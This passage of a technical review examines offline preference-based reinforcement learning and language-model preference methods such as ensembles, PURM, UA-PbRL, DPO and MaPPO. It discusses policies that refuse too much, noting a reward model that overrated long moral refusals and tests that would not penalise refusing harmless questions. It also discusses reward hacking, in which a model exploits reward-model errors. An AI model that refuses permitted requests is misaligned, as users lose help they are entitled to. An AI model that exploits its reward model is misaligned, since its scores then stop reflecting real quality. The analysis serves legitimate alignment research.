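Shin and colleagues kept five tasks on which uninformative rewards did clearly worse than the true reward: two mazes, traffic merging, HalfCheetah random and a kitchen task. The mazes are the best tests, because their recordings show a ball travelling between random places and only the reward identifies the goal. HalfCheetah random is a poor test, because a policy trained with zero rewards already scores 80 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The kitchen task is also doubtful, since its published scores round to 0.3 with either true or zero rewards.

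They also built tasks whose recordings rarely show the desired behaviour. In one, the data were 1,000 random attempts to control a cart with a pole attached. The random attempts balanced the pole for 23 of 200 steps, while the policy trained on preferences balanced it for 111, an improvement that copying the recordings could not have produced.

### Why staying near the recordings can be enough

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) explained why wrong rewards can work even when the recordings are mediocre. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, using zero rewards, random rewards between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with their signs reversed.

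Many offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions that the recordings don't contain. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. Staying among recorded states forever is then worth at least −100, however wrong the rewards are. If the algorithm values leaving those states at −200, the best policy is to stay. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data the survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it is given, subject to staying within the recorded states and actions.

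Staying within the data leads to good behaviour only if the data have a second property, which they call positive bias. Among the policies that stay within the data, those that do well on the wrong reward must also do well on the true one. Hopper's recordings stop when it falls, so a policy can remain among recorded states only by staying upright. Simple imitation doesn't ensure that it stays upright, because a recorded action can lead to a fall several steps later. A pessimistic value function carries the low value of the fall back to that action, so the policy can avoid the action.

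The next table shows their results for ATAC, an algorithm with provable pessimism. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
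| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper medium, all three wrong rewards did better than the true one. The reward matters more with the replay recordings, because they come from many versions of an agent and show many ways to stay upright. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, however well it runs, so wrong rewards halve the score with a mixture of medium and expert recordings. With expert recordings alone, almost any policy that stays close to them is good.

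The algorithm matters as well. Conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 on Walker2d medium with true rewards and 2.0 with zero rewards.

Li and colleagues also helped these policies by deleting the falls from the Hopper and Walker2d data when training on wrong rewards. If the falls had stayed in, each would have ended an episode at a value of 0, and a policy trained on reversed rewards could have done best by falling immediately. Deleting the falls can raise the score even with the true reward. On Hopper random, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward, 18.8 with the true reward after the falls were deleted, and 22.6 with zero rewards and no falls.

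They also chose the strength of the pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, using test episodes scored by the true reward, which an offline learner doesn't have. For 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, they marked success as the end of an episode, which distinguishes successful recordings from the others. With that change, ATAC inserted a peg in 82% of trials with true rewards, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with reversed rewards. Without it, all recordings last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally have no positive bias.

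### How this fits with the failure theorem

Li and colleagues' result is consistent with the theorem that greedy use of the maximum likelihood estimate can fail. Their guarantee requires either a correct reward or favourable data, and the theorem's four-option example has neither. Options 1 and 2 are bad but make up almost all of the example's comparisons, so a policy that stayed near the data would keep choosing them.

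The survival instinct keeps a policy near behaviours that are common in the recordings, but the reward model can still be wrong about a common behaviour if people rarely compared it. A dataset might contain 1,000 recordings of a dangerous shortcut and only one comparison that involves it. If the shortcut won that comparison, the reward model could overrate it, and the survival instinct would not keep the policy away from it because the shortcut is well represented in the recordings.

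The two lines of work also favour different data. The guarantees for pessimistic reward learning need comparisons that cover a good policy, which is more likely with varied recordings. But varied recordings also allow more bad policies that stay within the data. Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data can reduce performance when the reward is poor.

This affects how to interpret the tests of UA-PbRL with human labels, which used Walker2d and HalfCheetah recordings from D4RL. Repeating the tests with every reward set to zero and the same risk-averse critic would show how much of the robots' cautious behavior came from the learned reward.

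### Choosing which pairs to label

Choosing informative pairs helps when people can label only a few, but not once the preference dataset's labels are fixed.

Shin and colleagues compared two ways of using an ensemble to choose pairs of segments. The first measures disagreement as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that prefer the first segment. The second estimates information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If half the models predict 0.51 and half predict 0.49, disagreement is at its maximum of 0.25, even though the predictions hardly differ. The information gain is 0.0002, compared with 0.37 if the predictions are 0.9 and 0.1.

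They used 10 labels for the small maze, 15 for the medium one and 200 for HalfCheetah. Choosing pairs by disagreement scored higher than choosing them at random on four of the five tasks they had kept, including the small maze (94 against 78) and the medium maze (86 against 72). Random choice scored higher on traffic merging, 110 to 89, although they write in the discussion that disagreement did better on all five. Choosing pairs by dropout often did worse than choosing them at random. On HalfCheetah medium, which they hadn't kept, training with every reward set to zero already scores about 95 on this scale, and the learned rewards all scored between 94 and 103.

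The most useful comparison may not be among the recorded pairs. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore collect preferences between simulated trajectories. Their method, Sim-OPRL, learns a model of the environment from the recordings and trains one policy for each reward model in an ensemble. It runs these policies in the learned environment and collects a preference for the pair of trajectories on which the reward models disagree most. A penalty keeps the policies away from places where the environment model is unreliable.

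This could solve Zhan and colleagues' two-step example, in which the dataset contains only left-right and right-left. If the environment model can predict both moves at each step, it can simulate left-left and right-right, and a few comparisons of those two would show which is better.

Sim-OPRL's guarantee has no coverage term for the reward, but it still requires recordings that cover a good policy well enough to predict its consequences. The number of labels grows as $1/(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss and $\varepsilon_T$ is the loss from errors in the environment model. If the permitted loss is 20 points, raising $\varepsilon_T$ from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of labels.

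The table gives the average number of labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Random recorded pairs | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Simulated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 |
| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah random | 108 | 71 | 50 |
| Sepsis treatment | not reached | 642 | 225 |

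Sim-OPRL's advantage over choosing the most uncertain recorded pairs is modest on the middle three tasks and large on the simulated treatment of sepsis. It needs a person who can judge imagined trajectories, and errors in the simulation could make a treatment look better than it is.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, return to recorded pairs but choose them by predicted value instead of immediate reward. From an ensemble of value functions $V_i$, they select the pair that maximises

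$$\big|(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1))-(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2))\big|$$

If one value function gives the two trajectories 10 and 4 and another gives them 3 and 7, the result is 10. If the functions differ only by a constant, the result is 0, as it should be, because no comparison could reveal the constant. The aim is to use labels to resolve differences that would change which policy is chosen.

OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor at steps where the value estimates vary most. If the discount drops from 0.99 to 0.7, a next state worth 100 adds 70 to the value of the current step instead of 99. This is pessimistic only when values are positive, since a next state worth −100 would add −70 instead of −99. The lower discount also leaves the step's own reward unchanged, even if that reward is the source of the error.

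Each task allowed ten labels. On ten Meta-World tasks, OPRIDE's scores averaged 67 (the paper prints 65.3), compared with 57 for the best earlier method. On six tasks with a four-legged robot crossing a maze, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and the best earlier method 52.8. A separate test on seven Meta-World tasks kept the discount adjustment and changed only how pairs were chosen. Scores averaged 58 with random pairs, 57 with pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement about rewards, and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. Choosing pairs by disagreement therefore gave no benefit over random choice here, unlike in most of Shin and colleagues' tests.

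Yang and colleagues ran the check that Li and colleagues had recommended by also training on wrong rewards. On an object-pushing task, zero rewards scored 57.5, close to OPRIDE's 59.1. The four earlier methods learned their rewards from ten labels and did worse than zero rewards, scoring between 1.8 and 30.7. A zero reward leaves the policy free to stay near the data, whereas a learned reward can steer it towards the wrong part of the data. On a sweeping task, OPRIDE's reward clearly helped, scoring 78.5 against 29.0 for zero rewards.

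### Getting more from a fixed set of labels

Two other methods can start from labels that already exist. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, published at NeurIPS in 2025, limit how far one comparison can separate two rewards. They replace the labels 1 and 0 with $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so the fitted gap for a pair with a single comparison is

$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

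With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap is 2.2 instead of infinite. Each comparison counts as 0.9 of a win and 0.1 of a loss, so all estimates are finite as long as a chain of comparisons connects the trajectories.

The limit doesn't depend on the amount of evidence. A pair compared a thousand times, with one side winning 73%, gets a gap of about 0.8 instead of 1, and more comparisons don't remove this bias. A prior of fixed strength would have less influence as comparisons accumulated. In Zhu and colleagues' three-option example, the worthless option that won its only comparison still ranks first with the limit, 2.2 above the best option.

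STAR's second part reduces overestimated values. It trains an additional value function that estimates future reward using only recorded actions, then penalises the policy for departing from the actions this function favours. Bai and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in a finite table, these estimates never exceed those of the ordinary value function. But both functions use the learned reward, so the estimates can still exceed the true values if the learned reward for a recorded action is too high.

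The tests of the method's separate parts used policies that could collect new experience and computer-generated labels. In one running task, the full method scored 714. It scored 609 without the label change, 580 without the policy penalty, and 492 without either. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ tended to work better on tasks with more labels, which is consistent with overfitting being worst when labels are few.

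*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) creates additional labels instead. Like Sim-OPRL, it simulates trajectories with a learned environment model, but the reward model labels the pairs itself. A filter keeps only pairs that the ensemble predicts with high confidence and little disagreement, and the reward model then trains on both the human and the generated labels. On D4RL tasks, Liu and colleagues report performance comparable to the baseline with fewer human labels.

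The filter removes doubtful labels, but it can't detect an error that all the models share. Suppose a worthless trajectory won its only comparison, and the ensemble then generates ten more labels in its favor with high confidence. If training treats these labels as real comparisons, the trajectory's record goes from 1–0 to 11–0. Under Newman's prior and against average opponents, its estimated reward rises from 0.69 to 2.48 without any new evidence.

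### Simulated and human labels

In their main tests, Shin and colleagues always labeled the segment with the higher true reward as preferred, so the labels contained no errors. The Sim-OPRL and OPRIDE papers don't describe any human raters in their main experiments either.

Shin and colleagues also had six people each answer 100 comparisons for the medium maze. When the pairs were chosen by disagreement, the policy scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 with the true reward. That is about 87 on their 0–100 scale, almost the same as the 86 from error-free labels. This is a favourable case, because people can easily see whether a ball is heading for a goal.

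Bai and colleagues used existing human labels for their offline tests, including 500 comparisons for Hopper medium-replay. STAR averaged 58.7 on four maze tasks and 91.5 on four walking and hopping tasks, while the best earlier preference method averaged 55.9 and 88.7. These gains of about 5% and 3% are far below the paper's advertised 29.7%. On four robot-arm tasks, STAR averaged 77.0, slightly below the best competing method's 79.3.

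Some of these tasks hardly test the reward. On Walker2d medium-expert, all five preference methods scored between 108 and 110, but Li and colleagues had reached 106 using an algorithm called implicit Q-learning with all rewards set to zero. Hopper medium-replay is more informative, because a standard reward network scored 11.6 and STAR scored 85.3. Implicit Q-learning with zero rewards had scored 16.5, so the standard network may have contributed nothing useful, although the two studies prepared the data differently.

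A policy trained on human labels can succeed with a poor reward if the recordings are favourable, so its success doesn't show that the reward model predicts people's preferences well. A policy that follows the raters' wishes more closely could also get a lower score, because D4RL scores policies by a reward written by its designers.

Uni-RLHF, a 2024 platform with public datasets, provides crowdsourced labels for a wider range of control tasks, including many from D4RL. The paper reports that policies trained on these labels are competitive with policies trained on hand-designed rewards. For the D4RL tasks, that comparison also needs a policy trained with zero reward, because the hand-designed reward may itself improve performance very little.

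## Language-model experiments: penalising uncertain rewards and adding prior knowledge

A robot policy trained offline can do well with a wrong reward because its training algorithm keeps it near the recordings. A language model usually gets less of this protection. The preference labels stay fixed while the policy generates new responses throughout training, so the reward model soon has to score text unlike anything people compared.

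Counting comparisons doesn't help here. With one comparison per response, the counted Beta prior would give every winner $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, and every loser $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$. The policy's own responses have no comparisons. Most language-model experiments therefore test whether penalising uncertain rewards stops the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, rather than studying rarely compared responses directly.

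### True reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this exploitation develops. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's preference labels, and trained the policy against the proxy. They used the gold score to check whether the responses were really improving.

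Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the original one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $\log d=a/b-1$ and is back at its starting value when $d$ is $e$ times as large. In terms of the divergence itself, the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the value at the peak. The proxy's score gives no warning of this decline.

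The constants changed smoothly with the proxy's number of parameters. Larger policies gained less from the training, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tried the usual penalty on KL divergence. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, so it had much the same effect as stopping earlier. This is weak support for treating the KL penalty as a form of pessimism.

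*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the size of the preference dataset but found no explicit law for its effect. Their formula predicts how far a policy can move before a given reward model fails, but not how much further it could move if the reward model were trained on ten times as many comparisons.

### Penalising disagreement in an ensemble

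Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The policy can exploit the mean, because if one model in five overrates a response by 10, the mean still rises by 2. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

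That condition is easier to meet when the models' errors are independent. If each of five models has a 30% chance of overrating a bad response, all five will overrate about one bad response in 412. A policy that tries thousands of responses will still find some of these. If the models share an error, taking the minimum gives no protection against it.

The experiments fit this reasoning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Coste and colleagues found that the two conservative rules reduce reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a study first released in 2023, but found that ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking, because their members can fail in the same way. In their tests, using the minimum could do worse than using the mean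 when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

Shared errors also make the variance too small. Suppose each model's score contains a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 and a private error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The disagreement between models reflects only the private error, while the average of five scores has an error with a standard deviation of about 1.02. Adding more models reduces only the private part, so the standard deviation of the average's error can't fall below 1.

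Taking the minimum has another weakness, because the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary for each prompt. If one model scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, that model always supplies the minimum and the rest have no influence.

In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue for an uncertainty estimate that can be added to an already trained reward model, because even ensembles of small adapters need a lot of computing resources.

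### One formula for three scoring rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three of these rules from one expression. Language-model training commonly maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the reward is known, the best policy for a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Now suppose that the reward model gives each response a distribution $p(r)$ instead of a single score. To find one number that can replace $r$, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who chooses a less favourable distribution $Q$ but pays a price for moving away from $p$:

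$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

Let $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which is $p$ tilted towards low rewards. Writing out the logarithms shows that, for any $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log C$$

The divergence on the right is never negative and is zero when $Q=Q^*$. The adversary therefore chooses $Q^*$, and the effective reward is

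$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to move away from $p$, and $\tilde r$ is the mean. When $\beta$ approaches zero, moving is free, and $\tilde r$ becomes the lowest reward that $p$ allows, which for an ensemble is the minimum score. In between, one can expand the logarithm:

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\dots$$

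Here $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\kappa_3$ the third central moment, which measures asymmetry. For a Gaussian distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues is exact, with a coefficient of $1/(2\beta)$.

Suppose $\beta=1$ and two responses have Gaussian rewards. The first has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its effective reward is $2.0-0.02=1.98$. The second has a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so its effective reward is $2.3-1.125$, or about 1.18. If the original policy was equally likely to produce either, training on the means would make the second response 1.35 times as likely as the first, while training on the effective rewards would make the first 2.2 times as likely as the second.

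The scores from a real ensemble may not follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose eight of ten models give a suspect response a score of 3 and the other two give it −1, similar to an example that Hahami and colleagues plot. The mean is then 2.2.

| $\beta$ | Effective reward | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −3.49 |

With $\beta=0.25$, the variance formula gives a score well below −1, even though no model gave a score lower than −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to single low scores and tends to give too high a result when there are few scores. But the variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of 71% for five models.

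They present $1/(2\beta)$ as a principled value for a coefficient that others tune by hand. But this value comes from using the same $\beta$ to control how far the policy may move and how far the adversary may move, and Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two values of $\beta$ need not be equal. The choice matters a great deal because $\beta$ is often small. With $\beta=0.1$, the uncertain response in the Gaussian example scores −8.95 instead of 1.18. Overstating its standard deviation by half would more than double the penalty.

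The mathematics doesn't show that pessimism is right, either. Averaging the ordinary objective over the possible rewards leaves only the mean, 2.3. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal, and it adds the variance term instead of subtracting it, giving 3.43. The case for subtracting is that training pushes a policy toward overrated responses, so the policy behaves somewhat like the adversary. The paper contains no experiments to test whether the resulting penalty improves a policy.

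### Learning a variance from preferences

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, did test a penalty during policy training. Their reward model, PURM, outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\right],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(\mu_1-\mu_2,\;\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$$

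A smaller variance makes the label more probable if the model ranks the pair correctly, and a larger variance does if it ranks the pair wrongly. The variance should therefore grow where labels contradict the model's ranking, rather than where labels are scarce. If a response won its only comparison, its variance shrinks once the model has fitted that label.

The code printed in the paper's appendix has a further problem. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability over random draws of $z$, whereas the formula uses the negative logarithm of the average probability. Suppose the model scores the winner 2 points below the loser. With no variance, the loss is 2.13. If $z$ is equally likely to be −4 or 0, the formula's loss falls to 1.35, but the code's loss rises to 2.36. Under the printed code, more variance increases the loss for every pair, even those the model ranks correctly. If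 the experiments used this code, training pushed all the variances down.

PURM doesn't use the variance directly as its penalty. Sun and colleagues reason that a standard deviation of 10 is harmless if the means are thousands apart, so they measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses:

$$\text{overlap}=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right)$$

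A response's uncertainty $u$ is its average overlap with up to 10,000 earlier responses, and the policy receives a reward of $\mu-\lambda u$. This measure can rank responses in the wrong order. If all the other responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a typical response has an uncertainty of 1. A response with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 has an uncertainty of only 0.44, and one with mean 6 and standard deviation 3 has 0.31. The penalty is meant to counter overrated responses with unusually high scores, but with $\lambda=10$ it widens this last response's lead over a typical one from 6 to about 12.9.

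Sun and colleagues started their reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and their policy from Qwen2.5-3B. They trained the reward model under test on half of the preference data and a separate model, which stood in for the true reward, on the other half. With a standard reward model, the policy's score from the stand-in began to fall after about 1,500 training steps. An ensemble of five delayed the fall slightly. With PURM, the score kept rising until about step 3,000 and reached a higher maximum.

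The penalty seems to matter, because PURM with $\lambda=0$ was only slightly better than the standard model. With $\lambda=100$, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. However, the stand-in was trained on the same preference datasets as the model under test, so the two probably share errors, and the policy could exploit those errors without lowering the measured reward.

It's less clear that the penalty responds to missing data. Sun and colleagues found that average uncertainty was 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. But the overlap also rises if the reward model gives all the answers in an unfamiliar field similar scores. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell. The number of labels stayed constant, so this shows that uncertainty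 responds to contradictory labels.

The paper also prints each final policy's responses to two questions: how much alcohol a person can drink per day, and how to get free clothes. The policy trained on the standard reward gave long moral refusals, while the PURM policy answered both questions. In these examples, the standard reward model overrated refusals.

### UA-PbRL on harmful prompts

Xu and colleagues expected caution to have the opposite effect on refusals. They reasoned that harmful sentences are rare in preference data, so the rewards for harmful answers are uncertain and a risk-averse policy should avoid them. They applied UA-PbRL to TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B, using 10,000 human-labelled pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and giving priority to the safer response. As in the robot tasks, the policy maximised the average of the worst 10% of predicted returns.

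The test used 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm. GPT-4o judged the responses, mainly on safety. Besides standard training, Xu and colleagues included distributional preference learning, which also learns a reward distribution and trains a risk-averse policy. This method treats the spread of rewards as the result of hidden differences in what raters want, not of a lack of data. The table gives win rates against each model before this training.

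| Method | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 53.2% | 59.3% |
| Distributional preference learning | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| UA-PbRL | 61.1% | 65.7% |

With 280 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. UA-PbRL beats standard training by 7.9 points on TinyLlama and 6.4 on Llama, and this advantage is probably real because it appears on both models. It beats distributional preference learning by 0.4 points on TinyLlama, or about one prompt, and by 2.8 points on Llama, or about eight prompts. Most of the gain may therefore come from learning a reward distribution and avoiding risk, which both methods do, and little from the Beta prior.

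Text generation removes one confounder found in the robot tasks. Adding a word to a response has no random effect on the text, so the policy has no noisy region to avoid. But the dataset introduces another confounder, because Xu and colleagues selected the 10,000 pairs so that safe responses outnumbered harmful ones, and the labels also favour safety. A policy that avoids harmful answers may be responding to their scarcity or to the labels. A dataset with few refusals would separate the two, because a policy that avoids rarely compared behaviour should then refuse less often.

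The tests also do not show how much the method increases evasive answers. Xu and colleagues write that they analyse this increase, but the table they refer to contains only win rates. Their only evidence is one example, in which a user asks how to falsify passports and driving licences. The standard model lists some methods, while the UA-PbRL model declines and then suggests asking on Quora or Reddit. Every test prompt came from a category of harm, so the tests would not have penalised a model for refusing too many harmless questions.

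The policies in these two studies had between 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026. The finding that larger policies overoptimise by similar amounts is a reason to expect overoptimisation to persist with size, but it doesn't show that an uncertainty penalty would still help. The basic measurements are also unfinished. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* still described accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

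### Direct preference optimisation

Many language models learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two of them. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss for the policy itself. With $y_w$ as the preferred response and $y_l$ as the other, it is $-\log\sigma(h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

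$$h=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $h$ is the reward gap that the policy implies. If a pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, as it does for an ordinary reward model. This affects the policy directly, because it can increase $h$ without limit by making the losing response ever less likely. Azar and colleagues made this argument in 2023. The parameter $\beta$ is meant to keep the policy near the original one, but for any value of $\beta$, the loss approaches its minimum only as the losing response's probability goes to zero.

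Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, give an example with two correct solutions to a simple arithmetic problem, the first labelled as preferred. A reward model gives them nearly equal scores of 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowers the log probability of the first from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the second from −43.4 to −443.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the value in their experiments, the implied reward gap is 29.3. Taken literally, this gap means the odds that a person prefers the first solution are about five trillion to one.

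Both good solutions have become far less likely. Since probabilities sum to 1, the lost probability must have moved to other responses, most of which nobody has compared. DPO can therefore push a policy away from the compared text without any reward model producing a false score.

Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula of Gao, Schulman and Hilton to them, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length didn't remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

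Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

$$\left(\frac{h}{\beta}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

For a single label, the best implied gap is now 0.5. For a thousand labels on one pair that split 730 to 270, it is 0.23. As with STAR's softened labels, the estimates are finite, but one lucky label still produces a larger gap than a thousand labels that mostly agree.

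### The prior in MaPPO

MaPPO, short for maximum a posteriori preference optimisation, adds information from a reward model to DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two responses' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\Delta\,\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

With $\Delta=1$, this loss is the same as DPO's. With a small $\Delta$, the losing response has little influence, so training raises the probability of the preferred response more than it lowers that of the other. In the arithmetic example, where $\Delta$ is 0.04, MaPPO raised the log probability of the preferred solution from −14.3 to −10.4, whereas DPO lowered it to −121.5.

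A test on held-out pairs showed the same effect. Among pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.1, DPO made both responses less likely in 75.9% of cases and MaPPO in 22.6%. The difference between the methods shrank as the score gap widened, as the formula implies.

The next table shows some of the main results. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, with an adjustment for length. Arena-Hard does the same for 500 technical questions against an older GPT-4.

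| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0: DPO | With MaPPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | With MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 30.6 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.5 | 28.4 | 22.4 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.7 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3 | 51.7 | 81.4 | 87.1 |

The gains are consistent and, except for the smallest model's gain on AlpacaEval, clearly larger than the reported errors of one to two points. Human raters also favoured MaPPO: a majority of the five raters per prompt preferred the MaPPO version of Qwen2.5-7B on 59.4% of 1,000 prompts. When GPT-4.1 compared the two versions directly, it preferred the MaPPO version only 52.9% of the time, with a standard error of 1.7 points.

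These results don't show that MaPPO fixes the divergence. For any $\Delta$ above zero, its loss still falls towards zero as the losing response's probability approaches zero, although Lan and colleagues argue that MaPPO guarantees a bounded ratio between the two responses' probabilities. In the arithmetic example, MaPPO lowered the losing response's log probability from −43.4 to −321.1. The implied reward gap is 28.2, almost the same as DPO's 29.3. MaPPO's loss for this pair is still about 0.2, so further training would keep widening the gap.

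The term "prior" is also misleading, because MaPPO is better understood as a way of weighting the losing responses. Real comparisons eventually outweigh a prior like Newman's, but MaPPO applies its factor to every comparison, so the factor's influence doesn't shrink as comparisons of the same pair accumulate. The factor also depends on which response won, whereas a prior should be fixed before anyone sees the labels.

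The weight also does not change when data is scarce, because it depends only on the difference between two scores. A pair on a topic with 10,000 comparisons and a pair on a topic with none get the same weight if their scores differ by the same amount. If the reward model wrongly gives a rare response a very high score, $\Delta$ is close to 1 and MaPPO applies the label almost as strongly as DPO does.

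The experiments couldn't have revealed this weakness, because the labels also came from a reward model. For each prompt, Lan and colleagues generated eight responses and labelled the highest-scoring one as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. The score difference therefore restores information lost in converting the scores to a binary label. Human labels would come from a different source, so the score difference might conflict with them. In one comparison, the scores came from an uncertainty-aware reward model, but the loss used only the score difference, not the uncertainty.

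A version that did respond to scarce data could use the uncertainty to soften the label. Suppose a reward model estimates a reward gap of 2 between two responses. If the standard deviation of that estimate is 0.2, the average Bradley-Terry probability is 0.88, and if it is 3, the probability is about 0.72. Training DPO on these probabilities instead of on a label of 1 would keep the implied reward gap from growing past about 2.0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. This would work only if the standard deviation were larger where comparisons were few, which PURM's training, for example, doesn't ensure.
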